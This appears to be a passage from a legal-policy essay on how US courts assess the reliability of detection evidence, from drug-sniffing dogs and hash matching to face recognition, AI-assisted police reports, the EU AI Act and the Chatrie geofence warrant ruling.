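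*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020) describes at least two ways this could happen. A handler can unintentionally cue the dog to alert, or can report an alert when the dog is not showing the trained behavior. Lit and colleagues counted alerts as the handlers reported them, so their totals do not distinguish between the two. Commenting on Lit and colleagues' study, UC Davis Health (2011) stressed that performance depends on more than how sensitive the dog's nose is and how well the dog is trained.

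The experiment shows that a certified team's false-positive rate can rise with the handler's expectations, and a roadside officer usually brings out the dog because something already seems suspicious. But the result does not mean that dogs are wrong as often at the roadside as they were in the experiment. The researchers had given the handlers a strong reason to expect scents where there were none, and they tested only 18 teams.

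This could greatly reduce precision. Suppose the handler's suspicion raises the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 20 percent. The factor *s*/*f* then falls from 99 to about 5, and the chance of finding drugs on the shaking driver after an alert falls from 92 percent to about 35 percent. The driver's nervousness would be evidence of drugs, but it would also make the alert less informative by raising the handler's suspicion. A judge who gave the alert the same weight as one unaffected by that suspicion, and then added the nervousness as further evidence, would be counting some of the officer's suspicion twice.

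Blind testing would help, because a handler who doesn't know where the drugs are can't steer the dog to them. But it would not reproduce a roadside stop, where the handler has a suspect in view. A better audit would also give handlers false information, as Lit and colleagues did, and measure how much their error rates rise. It would have to test the handler and dog together. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field*, a study of canine testing, said that a dog may not work the same way for someone else. If so, Aldo's 2004 certificate, earned with another handler, revealed little about how the dog would perform with Wheetley.

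In its *Harris* brief, the privacy group EPIC called for research and national standards for future detection techniques. The Court set no such standards, and it did not define what makes a certifying organization bona fide.

### How companies match files

A program that matches files has no handler to influence it. Companies such as Google use hashing to find copies of known child sexual abuse material. An employee looks at an image and classifies it as illegal, and the company stores the image's hash, a short string of characters that software computes from the file's contents. The software then hashes each new upload and compares the result with the stored hashes.

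When Google finds a match, it reports the file to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse that passes such reports to police. The D.C. Circuit (2026) explained in *United States v. Johnson* that no law requires Google to look for this material, but federal law requires it to report what it finds. Sometimes a Google employee or contractor first opens the file to confirm the match, and sometimes the system sends the report with no human check.

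The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) quotes earlier decisions that describe a hash as a digital fingerprint or a catalogue of every pixel. Those descriptions fit the strictest kind of hashing, in which changing a single pixel produces a different hash. But people resize and edit images, so companies also use tools that recognize near copies. An affidavit in *Lowers*, which FindLaw reproduces in part, described Google's system as finding "exact or very similar" images. The D.C. Circuit also noted that a matched file may not be identical to the known one.

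A match is therefore strong evidence that an upload is identical to or closely resembles a file that somebody once classified. The strength of that evidence depends on the error rates, as it does with dogs, but file matching can be far more accurate. Suppose one upload in a million is known abuse material and the software wrongly matches one innocent file in a billion. A billion uploads would then produce about 1,000 correct matches and one false one. The precision would be 99.9 percent even though the material is very rare.

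That calculation assumes that the stored files are labeled correctly. If employees had misclassified 2 percent of them, and people uploaded those as often as the rest, about 2 percent of matches would be wrong even if the software compared hashes perfectly. An auditor who tested only the software would miss these errors. A fairly simple remedy would be to have a second reviewer check a random sample of the stored files.

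A match also doesn't show who uploaded the file. In a Wisconsin case about a video on Snapchat, investigators needed information from the internet provider to identify the likely uploader, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). Even then, the subscriber may share the connection with others in the household.

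### Whether a match lets police open the file

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police don't need a warrant to repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they go no further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Supreme Court held that a federal agent could then inspect the parcel without a warrant because it was virtually certain that the agent would find nothing else of significance.

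Courts generally let police open a user's file without a warrant if a Google employee has already opened it. Federal appeals courts disagree about files that only software has examined.

In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit let a detective open files that Microsoft's software had matched. The detective already knew of the match, and opening the files merely confirmed it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit concluded that a match made it virtually certain that the detective would see only what a Google employee had already seen. The defendant had not contested the lower court's finding that hash matching was highly reliable.

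The Eleventh Circuit agreed with them in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). Google had found a file in a Gmail account through an automated match, and the judges held that the match itself was a private search. They acknowledged that most of the circuit's earlier cases had involved review by a "flesh-and-blood individual", but the agents who opened the file had learned nothing new.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software reported the defendant's email attachments because they matched images that Google employees had earlier classified as child pornography. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments. An officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then described the images in detail when applying for warrants to search the defendant's email account and home.

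The judges thought this went beyond Google's search in two ways. The officer learned exactly what the pictures showed, while Google's report had given only a general category. Also, Google's employees had looked only at other copies of the images, not at the defendant's own files. The judges reasoned that a person does not lose privacy in a file because a stranger's copy is in a database.

The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Maher* (2024). Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th* (2024) quotes the judges' account of the facts, in which they stress that no one at Google had looked at the file before reporting it. The judges accepted that a match may give police probable cause for a warrant, but held that it does not allow them to open the file without one. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit agreed in *Lowers*, comparing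 files in a private Google Drive account to papers in a filing cabinet.

By July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit counted three appeals courts on each side, including itself. Courts within a single state can also apply different rules. In September 2025, a federal trial court in Wisconsin held that an officer "clearly expands" the private search by viewing an image that nobody at the company has examined, according to the state public defender's office in *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). Four months later, in the Snapchat case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that police had not exceeded the private search by watching a video that no one at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed.

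### What the match proves and who may authorize looking

This disagreement has little to do with whether hashing works. The judges in *Maher* could accept that a match is good evidence and still require a warrant, much as the Supreme Court in *Johnson* accepted that the officers had smelled opium but still required one. In *Coolidge*, the Court rejected New Hampshire's argument that any magistrate would have issued the warrant anyway, an argument that would apply to almost every hash case.

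A serious counterargument is that if a private search has already removed the user's privacy in the file, opening it invades nothing and a magistrate has nothing to authorize. This argument depends heavily on accurate matching, because a false match would lead an officer to open an innocent person's private photograph. Testing can therefore strengthen the reasoning in *Reddick* and *Miller*, but it can do much less to answer the judges in *Wilson*, who would want a warrant even for a match that was certain to be right.

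But the *Wilson* rule makes a user's protection depend, oddly, on a company's staffing decision. Police can open a file without a warrant if a Google employee glanced at it before reporting it, and they need a warrant if no employee did. A company that wanted to spare police from getting warrants could have its employees look at more private files.

Requiring a warrant would do little harm in most of these cases. *What Google Finds the Government Sees* (2026), an article by the conservative advocacy group Independent Women, points out that NCMEC and the platform already hold copies, so the suspect can't destroy the evidence. It also cites the three-minute median review in Utah and argues that the value of a warrant does not lie in how often judges refuse one.

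That argument is persuasive only if the application contains something worth reviewing. A useful affidavit would state whether a person had opened the file, whether the match was exact or approximate, and who had classified the original image. The magistrate could then limit the search to the reported file until police showed reason to search the rest of the account. In *Wilson*, the magistrate saw a detailed description of the images only because the officer had already opened them, so the magistrate did not review that search before it happened.

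Courts that find a violation do not always exclude the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reported that the Second Circuit relied on the good-faith exception to uphold the refusal to suppress in *Maher*. The conviction in *Lowers* also stood; the defendant had confessed months after the unlawful search and directed officers to incriminating evidence, according to the Defender Services Office's *Fourth Circuit Holds Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Widening Circuit Split* (2026). But the Ninth Circuit overturned the conviction in *Wilson*, and the federal trial court in Wisconsin held that good faith did not apply. In *Johnson*, the D.C. Circuit assumed without deciding that police had needed a warrant and resolved the case on other grounds.

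Lexipol's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet*, written to train police officers, advises that a match may support probable cause but does not replace a warrant. An officer who follows that advice avoids the dispute.

### Where the dog analogy breaks down

A dog's alert to a smell and a hash program's match to a file are both evidence of something that exists now. Software that predicts which people are likely to be involved in crime is a harder case. The law professor Michael Rich discussed it in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, which Elizabeth Joh reviewed for Jotwell in 2015. Joh imagines a program that uses a man's social connections, criminal record and social media posts to identify him as highly likely to commit a violent crime, then alerts an officer. The officer stops and frisks the man and finds an illegal gun.

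Rich argues that the program's output alone could not justify the stop. The law requires suspicion of this individual, based on the totality of the circumstances, and a program can weigh only the information it receives. An officer on the street might see that the man is wearing a hospital uniform and waiting for a bus with his daughter. If those facts are not in the program's data, a person has to consider whether they change the prediction. Rich accepts that the prediction may contribute to suspicion, but argues that a human must combine it with the other circumstances.

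One objection to Rich's point is that a dog also ignores everything except the smell, yet *Harris* lets a court presume probable cause from its alert. Part of the answer is that other facts can overcome the presumption, and the officer at the scene and later the judge must still consider them. But this narrows Rich's point to a reason for keeping a person who can notice unusual facts, and it doesn't show that those facts would often change the result. If 95 percent of a program's alerts were correct even with all the unusual cases counted, the human check would help relatively few people, though it might matter a great deal to them. Whether an accurate alert also needs an explanation is a separate question.

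The law professor Andrew Ferguson, whose article Joh reviewed alongside Rich's, is more optimistic. He thinks large databases could give police far more detail about a suspect than an officer or informant could, and might lead them to rely less on race, class and neighborhood as stand-ins for suspicion.

Rich has a stronger case on testing. He points out that a predictive program is far more complex than a dog's sniff, both for the officer who acts on it and for the judge who must evaluate it. The program is also harder to test. A dog's trainer knows which car contains cocaine because he hid it there, but nobody can set up a street in which the tester knows who will commit a crime. The tester has to compare predictions with past records, and arrest records show only whom the police caught, which depends partly on where they looked. Such tests can't produce the error rates Kagan trusted, which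 came from tests whose designers knew the right answers.

Errors would also be hard to find in databases that many people maintain. Rich doubts that defendants could do much about them after *Herring v. United States* (2009), and fears that "bad data and benign neglect could flourish". In *Herring*, the Supreme Court admitted evidence from an arrest based on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn but left in its database. To have evidence excluded under that decision, a defendant generally has to show deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or negligence that is recurring or systemic. A person stopped because of one wrong entry will rarely have the records to prove any of these.

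### Courts and untested technology

Courts have long deferred to officers' judgments about suspicion. *The Automated Fourth Amendment* (Sinha, 2024) found that the law has not required scrutiny of a tool's reliability when officers rely on a machine for part of that judgment. The paper analyzed numerous state and federal opinions on technology that police use to detect crime or identify suspects, including gunshot detectors, face recognition and predictive software.

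Searches that find nothing seldom reach a court, so these opinions show how judges reason but not how often the tools are wrong. Sinha proposes requiring courts to assess a technology's reliability when they decide whether a search or seizure was reasonable, and she offers a framework for doing so. She recommends policy changes outside the courts for the many stops and searches that never lead to a prosecution.

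*Harris* does not rule this out. Kagan rejected a fixed list of evidence, but her reasoning starts from proof that the dog performs reliably in controlled settings. Many newer tools might not meet even that standard. The Innocence Project (2025) argued in a brief that ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that reports gunfire to police, had not been tested robustly enough to justify a stop. The group wanted prosecutors to establish its reliability before police could use it to support reasonable suspicion, the lower standard that applies to brief stops.

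The brief also argues that ShotSpotter alerts lead to evidence of gun crimes too rarely for police to rely on them without corroboration. Kagan distrusted this kind of field evidence, and it has a similar weakness here, because a person who fires a gun may leave before officers arrive. But an officer who stops someone near the microphone needs a reason to suspect that person, and even a detector that recognized gunshots perfectly would not provide one.

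Fraerman (2024), in *Relying on Unreliable Tech*, is more pessimistic than Sinha about what judges can do. After examining ShotSpotter, face recognition and rapid DNA machines, Fraerman concludes that the Fourth Amendment gives defendants no meaningful way to challenge a tool's reliability. Fraerman calls for regulation outside the courts and argues that if police keep using unreliable tools, judges should suppress the resulting evidence.

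A regulator could test each product once, which makes more sense than asking hundreds of magistrates to judge its engineering. The magistrate would still have to decide what an alert means for a particular place and person, and could do so only if the officer's affidavit named the tool and gave its error rates.

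## What judges are told in face recognition cases and AI-written police statements

A magistrate who doesn't know police used a tool can't ask for its error rate. In several recent cases, police used face recognition to find a suspect and, according to the suspects' lawyers, told the magistrate little or nothing about it.

### The arrest of Alain Osorio

Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, was trying to find out who had presented a fraudulent check at a bank. Face recognition software pointed to Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested and jailed. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

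In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arresting someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

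This ruling only lets the case continue. Judges generally assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and nobody has yet found that Kilmer misled anyone. Osorio alleges that the detective failed to investigate properly, and that under the department's own policy, face recognition can provide leads but cannot establish identity by itself.

Finding out where Osorio had been that day showed that the match was wrong. Testing the software could have shown only how often such matches are wrong. A magistrate who knew that the case rested on a match could have asked whether anyone had checked Osorio's whereabouts.

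*Harris* lets a court presume probable cause from a certified dog's alert. A face match should still need corroboration, partly because of how a face search works.

### What a face search returns

Police give a face recognition program a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. The program converts the face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the highest-scoring faces.

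Lawyers for Robert Dillon, a Florida man who is suing over his arrest, explain what follows from this in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). A score of 93 percent measures how close two templates are, not the chance that the pictures show the same person. If the list contains several people, at most one of them can be the culprit, and none of them is if the culprit is not in the database. Unlike a drug-sniffing dog, which can walk past a car with no drugs in it without alerting, a program set to return the closest faces will find some for almost any picture.

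Large databases make lookalikes more likely. A Florida system called FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's license photographs. If a program wrongly matched one in a million pictures of other people, a single search of that database would return about 38 wrong pictures.

Accuracy also depends on the quality of the probe image. License photographs show people facing the camera in good light, while surveillance pictures are often dark, blurred or taken from above. Testers could measure how quickly errors increase as the picture gets worse, and police could then refuse to search with pictures below a set standard. This is probably the most useful contribution testing could make in these cases. Dillon's lawyers allege that the training materials for FACES acknowledge the problem but set no numerical threshold for image quality.

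Human review of the results is a limited safeguard. According to the same complaint, professional face examiners erred about 30 percent of the time, on average, in simulations of the task.

### Robert Dillon and the photo lineup

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, answered a call from a McDonald's, where a girl under 12 told them that a man had repeatedly asked if she wanted to leave with him. The sheriff's office ran surveillance pictures through face recognition, which returned Dillon as a possible match. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach.

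A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a lineup of six. According to the ACLU of Florida, which helps represent him, police obtained an arrest warrant using only the match and the employee's choice. They arrested Dillon at home in August 2024, in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

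Dillon sued in June 2026. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, knew of several facts that pointed away from Dillon and left them out of the affidavit. Dillon had firmly denied the crime, and his distinctive features did not match the suspect's. A search of license plate records had not placed his vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The probe image was allegedly an officer's phone photograph of a security monitor, according to IBTimes UK.

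The employee had also described the suspect as a regular who had come in several times in the preceding weeks. Someone living 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular at that restaurant. The plate records are weaker evidence, because cameras do not cover every road and Dillon could have traveled in another car. But a magistrate who knew both where Dillon lived and what the employee had said would have had an obvious reason to question whether Dillon was the suspect.

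These remain allegations. If they are true, a rule against searching with poor images might have prevented the match. Reading the affidavit alone would not have revealed the omissions, but anyone who compared it with the police file could have found them.

The lineup is harder to deal with because it looks like independent evidence. Police normally fill a lineup with people who resemble their suspect. Here the software had chosen the suspect because he resembled the man in the surveillance pictures, so he probably looked more like the culprit than the others did. Dillon's lawyers argue that a witness who picks such a person merely repeats the software's error.

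The odds calculation used for drug dogs also works for a lineup:

odds after the pick = odds before the pick × (chance of picking a guilty suspect / chance of picking an innocent one).

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a suspect has a 20 percent chance of being guilty before the lineup, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. If police suspected an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his looks, the witness might pick him 10 percent of the time. A guilty suspect is then 6 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, and a pick raises the chance of guilt from 20 to 60 percent. If software selected the innocent man as a lookalike, the witness might pick him 50 percent of the time. The ratio then falls from 6 to 1.2, and a pick raises the chance of guilt only to about 23 percent. A magistrate who doesn't know where the suspect's name came from can't tell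 which ratio to use.

Detroit police had made a similar mistake in January 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams at his home over a theft from a boutique and held him for about thirty hours. As Jones (2026) recounts in a law review note, officers showed Williams two images from the shop's cameras, and he told them he was not the man shown. Police had obtained a felony warrant after a face match and a photo lineup. The person who viewed the lineup, a security contractor, had watched the footage but had not seen the theft. Williams's lawyers alleged that the detective did not tell the magistrate this or how poor the probe image was.

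A single question about what the witness had actually seen might have prevented Williams's arrest. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest someone on a face match followed only by a lineup. The city also agreed to audit past cases in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Such an audit can find other people like Williams, but only after they have been arrested.

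Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the US that followed incorrect face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count, because there is no reliable total of face searches and some wrongful arrests have probably never become public. In one of the most recent cases, the same sheriff's office that ran the search for Dillon allegedly relied on a false match to arrest Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

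### The undisclosed search in Cleveland

A judge has made findings about the affidavit in the Cleveland case. On February 14, 2024, someone robbed and shot a man, who walked home and died in his apartment. A surveillance camera recorded the attack, but not clearly enough to identify anyone. Police later watched footage from the neighborhood and thought a man in it looked like the killer. The footage showed him leaving an apartment building about a block from the scene and walking to a convenience store.

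They took this footage to a fusion center, an office where police agencies share intelligence. Staff there searched for the man's face with Clearview AI, a commercial service. The search returned eight photographs, two of Qeyeon Tolbert and six of other people, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), which describes the group's brief supporting the defendant.

The detective's affidavit for a warrant to search Tolbert's home mentioned neither the software nor the other candidates. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers points out in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) that the affidavit said police had "received an identification" from the fusion center, and that the detective had been warned that the result was only a lead. A judge issued the warrant, police found a handgun and other evidence in the apartment, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder.

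The trial judge excluded the evidence. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* notes that the ruling cited Clearview's disclaimer, which tells police to treat its results as leads and verify them independently. The disclaimer was not a strong basis for the decision, because a company may write one to protect itself and this one gives no error rate. The defense had also argued that face recognition results are inadmissible at trial, but a warrant can rest on inadmissible evidence, such as hearsay.

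In September 2025 an appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether the affidavit contained deliberate or reckless falsehoods, or whether the rest of it was sufficient. In January 2026 the judge ruled for Tolbert on both points and excluded the evidence again. The state appealed three days later.

Nobody has shown that Clearview's software was wrong about Tolbert, and it may well have correctly identified the man who walked to the store. The officers themselves had decided, by comparing two videos, that this man was also the killer. The search might therefore pass an audit that checked only whether the software had identified the right man.

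The magistrate could have examined the officers' reasoning if the affidavit had set it out. Honest officers would have written that an unclear video showed the killer, that they thought a man who lived nearby resembled him, and that a face search had produced Tolbert's name among others. Some judges might have found this sufficient, since the man had come from a building a block from the crime. But Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues, in *State v. Tolbert*, argued that once the court removed the falsehoods, there was no probable cause to search one particular apartment in a building with many. The magistrate could not consider either view because the affidavit used the word "identification" instead of describing this evidence.

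### Proving that an affidavit was misleading

The Ohio courts were applying the Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware*, under which judges disregard an officer's deliberate or reckless falsehoods in a warrant affidavit and assess what remains. *Franks* concerned false statements, but lower courts have extended it to omissions, adding the missing facts to the affidavit and assessing the corrected version.

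People who never stand trial can use the same method when they sue. CJI (2024), a police training institute in Arkansas, summarizes an Eleventh Circuit decision about Sylvester, whose arrest warrant was based on an affidavit that omitted important facts. When the judges added those facts, the affidavit did not show even arguable probable cause. They held that qualified immunity would not protect the officer if a jury found he had left out the facts intentionally or recklessly. Dillon's lawyers are making much the same argument.

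The rule does little about honest mistakes. The Court said in *Franks* that an affidavit need not be correct in every detail, as long as the officer "believed or appropriately accepted" the information as true. An officer who sincerely thinks that a 93 percent score means near certainty may be careless without being reckless. A suspect can therefore be worse off when police know little about their own tools. Training and written warnings help because an officer who has received them will find it harder to plead ignorance.

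*Franks* also lets defendants challenge only the honesty of the police, not that of a private informant they quote. The Court added that police cannot avoid the rule by passing a lie through an officer who doesn't know it is false. So a defendant might be able to challenge an analyst who knowingly presented a weak match as a firm identification. If the software was wrong but the analyst and the detective both reported its result accurately, there would be no lie to challenge, and the defendant would have to argue that the match was too unreliable to establish probable cause.

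A defendant must also know that police used the software. Criminal Legal News describes reports in which officers write that they identified a vehicle after reviewing footage and investigating further, without mentioning an algorithm. A defense lawyer who reads such a report has no reason to request the search results. Even a defendant who knows about the search may not get the results. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 crack cocaine sale after a FACES search in 2015. Lynch maintained that the match was false. According to Dillon's lawyers, he could not get enough information before trial to challenge the system.

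Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio and Dillon, so there was no evidence for a court to suppress. Both sued only after the arrests had harmed them, and to win damages, each must overcome the officer's immunity.

### Adding an opponent to the warrant hearing

One proposal is to let an independent lawyer, sworn to secrecy, question the officer and argue against the warrant on the suspect's behalf before the magistrate decides. The suspect usually can't attend because they might hide evidence or flee if warned of a search or arrest.

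The Supreme Court observed in *Franks* that the usual inquiry, with only one side present, is "likely to be less vigorous", and it used this as a reason to allow challenges afterwards. An adversarial hearing would allow some of those challenges before the warrant is issued. The Australian states of Queensland and Victoria already have a Public Interest Monitor, who can question applicants for certain surveillance warrants and make arguments to the judge.

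Face recognition cases suit this approach unusually well, because there is often time to ask questions and the important ones are simple, such as how police got this person's name, who else was on the list, and whether the witness saw the crime. O'Connell applied for the Dillon warrant almost nine months after the incident at the McDonald's, so a hearing would have caused no serious delay. In Cleveland, a lawyer who asked how the fusion center had identified the suspect would have uncovered the software search, unless the detective lied.

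The obvious objection is the staff time required. *Unwarranted Warrants?* covered about 33,000 Utah applications over nearly three years, about 11,500 a year. Half an hour of a lawyer's time on each would take about 5,750 hours a year, the work of three or four people. That is less than one might expect, but it leaves out preparation, night shifts and the additional time of judges and officers. Many of the applications were for routine blood tests in drunk-driving cases, where a delay could destroy the evidence. Limiting the hearings to non-urgent applications that rely on software would take much less time.

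A more serious problem is that a lawyer who sees only the affidavit knows no more than the magistrate does. To find the license plate search in Dillon's case, the lawyer would have needed access to the police file or an officer willing to answer a general question about contrary evidence. Police would also have to disclose their use of software, or nobody would know that the case qualified for a hearing. A standard form could require that disclosure. New Jersey legislators are considering a narrower measure, a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. ID Tech reports that the bill has advanced through a committee.

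### The oath and the Arizona trooper

The officer's answers in such a hearing would carry more weight if given under oath. A November 2026 case in Arizona raised the question of what an officer's oath means when software helped write the statement.

A state trooper arrested a driver on suspicion of driving under the influence. Officers make most such arrests without a warrant, so a judicial officer must decide soon afterwards whether there was probable cause to hold the person. The trooper's written statement disclosed that an AI tool had helped produce it. The court commissioner who reviewed the statement could not find probable cause and released the suspect (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). The county prosecutor later issued a warning to police.

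A named officer who swears to a set of facts accepts responsibility for their truth and can be prosecuted for lying. The officer therefore has a reason to be careful before the magistrate sees anything, and a court has someone to question later, as a *Franks* challenge requires. A program's only information about what happened at the roadside is its input, and it cannot be prosecuted for perjury.

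The opposing view is that none of this changed in Arizona. The trooper had been at the scene, and he adopted the text by submitting it. Police have long sworn to words that other people helped write, since prosecutors edit affidavits and Utah officers start from templates. If the standard in *Franks* is whether the officer believed or appropriately accepted the information, a trooper who reads a draft carefully and agrees with it meets that standard. He can go to prison for a deliberate lie in it even if he didn't choose the words.

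This seems right as an account of legal responsibility, and if the commissioner objected only to the involvement of AI, the decision probably went too far. The trooper could have confirmed the facts in person, under oath. But the trooper's adoption of the statement is less convincing as evidence that it is accurate. Suppose a program adds that the driver's speech was slurred, a common phrase in such reports. A tired trooper who half remembers the stop may find the sentence plausible and leave it in without lying. If the driver later proves the detail false, the trooper can truthfully explain that the software wrote it and he missed it, which sounds like negligence rather than perjury. So AI drafting can weaken the oath even though the penalty for perjury stays the same.

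The law professor Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. Its effects can extend well beyond one hearing, because it influences decisions about detention, suppression and plea bargains as well as probable cause.

An audit could help a good deal here. Some of these tools draft reports from body camera audio, so auditors could compare a sample of reports with the recordings and count the details that the recordings don't support. They could also find officers who regularly sign drafts without changing a word. They would need the original drafts to do this, which a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police to keep. But a recording can't confirm that a driver smelled of alcohol, so the court still depends on the trooper for that.

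The Arizona decision also gives officers a reason to hide their use of software. The trooper's statement disclosed the use of software and the suspect went free, while the Cleveland detective left that out of his affidavit and got his warrant. If disclosure leads to automatic refusal, some officers will stop disclosing. A commissioner who questioned the officer instead would avoid rewarding concealment.

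### The European Union's double requirement

European Union law requires both an assessment and an independent decision for one use of face recognition. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, generally forbids police to use live remote biometric identification in public places. This technology scans people from a distance as they pass and compares them with a database. The exceptions are for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes, which do not include check fraud. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

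Before using such a system, police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers who might be affected, how they might be harmed and how people will oversee the system. Police must normally also register the system in an EU database. Each use needs prior authorization from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The judge or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must keep it within strict limits of time, place and the people sought.

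In an urgent case, police may start without authorization, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

The two requirements cover different things. An assessment can establish that a system is acceptable in general, but even with more thorough testing of the cameras, it can't determine whether police should scan a particular railway station on a particular afternoon to find one suspect.

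Article 5 would not have applied to Osorio, Dillon, Tolbert or Williams, because police searched for their faces in recorded images. Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a weaker rule for such searches. Police must request authorization in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are making the first identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. That exemption would probably cover most of the searches described here.

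Both articles forbid police to rely solely on the system's output when making a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person. Judge Meredith's holding in Kentucky was similar. The articles would rule out an arrest based on a match alone, but police in a case like Dillon's could point to the employee's choice from the lineup as additional evidence. Detroit's rule is stricter on this point because it does not accept a lineup as sufficient support for a match.

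## Geofence warrants and the decision on how far a search may reach

Osorio and Dillon say that police arrested them because software picked the wrong man, and better software might have spared them. But a search can go wrong even with accurate data, if it takes in too many people who had nothing to do with the crime. Police sometimes seek a geofence warrant when they know where and when a crime happened but have no suspect. They draw a virtual boundary around the scene, and the warrant requires a technology company to hand over data about the phones inside it at the time.

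### From 19 phones to three names

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a robbery in Midlothian, Virginia. At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man handed a credit union teller a note demanding $100,000. He pulled out a gun, made the manager open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighboring church, apparently talking on a cell phone, but police could find out nothing more.

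On June 14 the officers applied to a Virginia magistrate for a warrant directed at Google. More than 500 million people had turned on Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, even when nobody was using the phone. The officers drew a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union. The circle covered about 17 acres and included the church. The warrant followed a three-stage procedure that Google had developed with law enforcement officials.

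| Stage | Phones | What Google handed over | Who chose the phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | Positions inside the circle from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., without names | The magistrate, by approving the circle and the hour |
| 2 | 9 | Positions anywhere from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., without names | The officers |
| 3 | 3 | Names and contact details | The officers |

One of the three names was Okello Chatrie's. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right afterward. According to Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, the evidence Chatrie later tried to suppress could include a matching gun, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and his confession.

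The magistrate decided only the first stage. For the other two, the warrant said that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the phones' movements with what they knew about the crime. It set no maximum number of phones and did not require the officers to return to the magistrate to explain their choices. The officers first asked for additional data on all 19 phones and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Google was the only outside check at that point, and it could have changed its policy at any time.

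The supposedly anonymous data from the second stage could also help identify the phones' owners. Three of the nine phones had traveled to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital. An officer who sees a phone leave a hospital and stop at a house can often work out whose phone it is.

### The ruling of June 29, 2026

The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. A panel of the Fourth Circuit then held that police had not needed a warrant, because obtaining two hours of location data was not a search. The full Fourth Circuit split seven to seven on whether it was a search. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that it was.

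Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of records showing which cell towers a phone used. Location History was much more precise and could show which floor of a building a phone was on. It also recorded the phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours of data reveal little about anyone's life, but Kagan answered that one visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private. She also thought a time limit meant little when police could choose, with hindsight, which hours to examine.

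The government also argued that Chatrie had given the data to Google voluntarily. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they share with a business, such as a bank. Kagan declined to apply the doctrine to information people give up "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would have dropped the question of privacy expectations and treated the location data as Chatrie's property, since he could edit, export or delete it.

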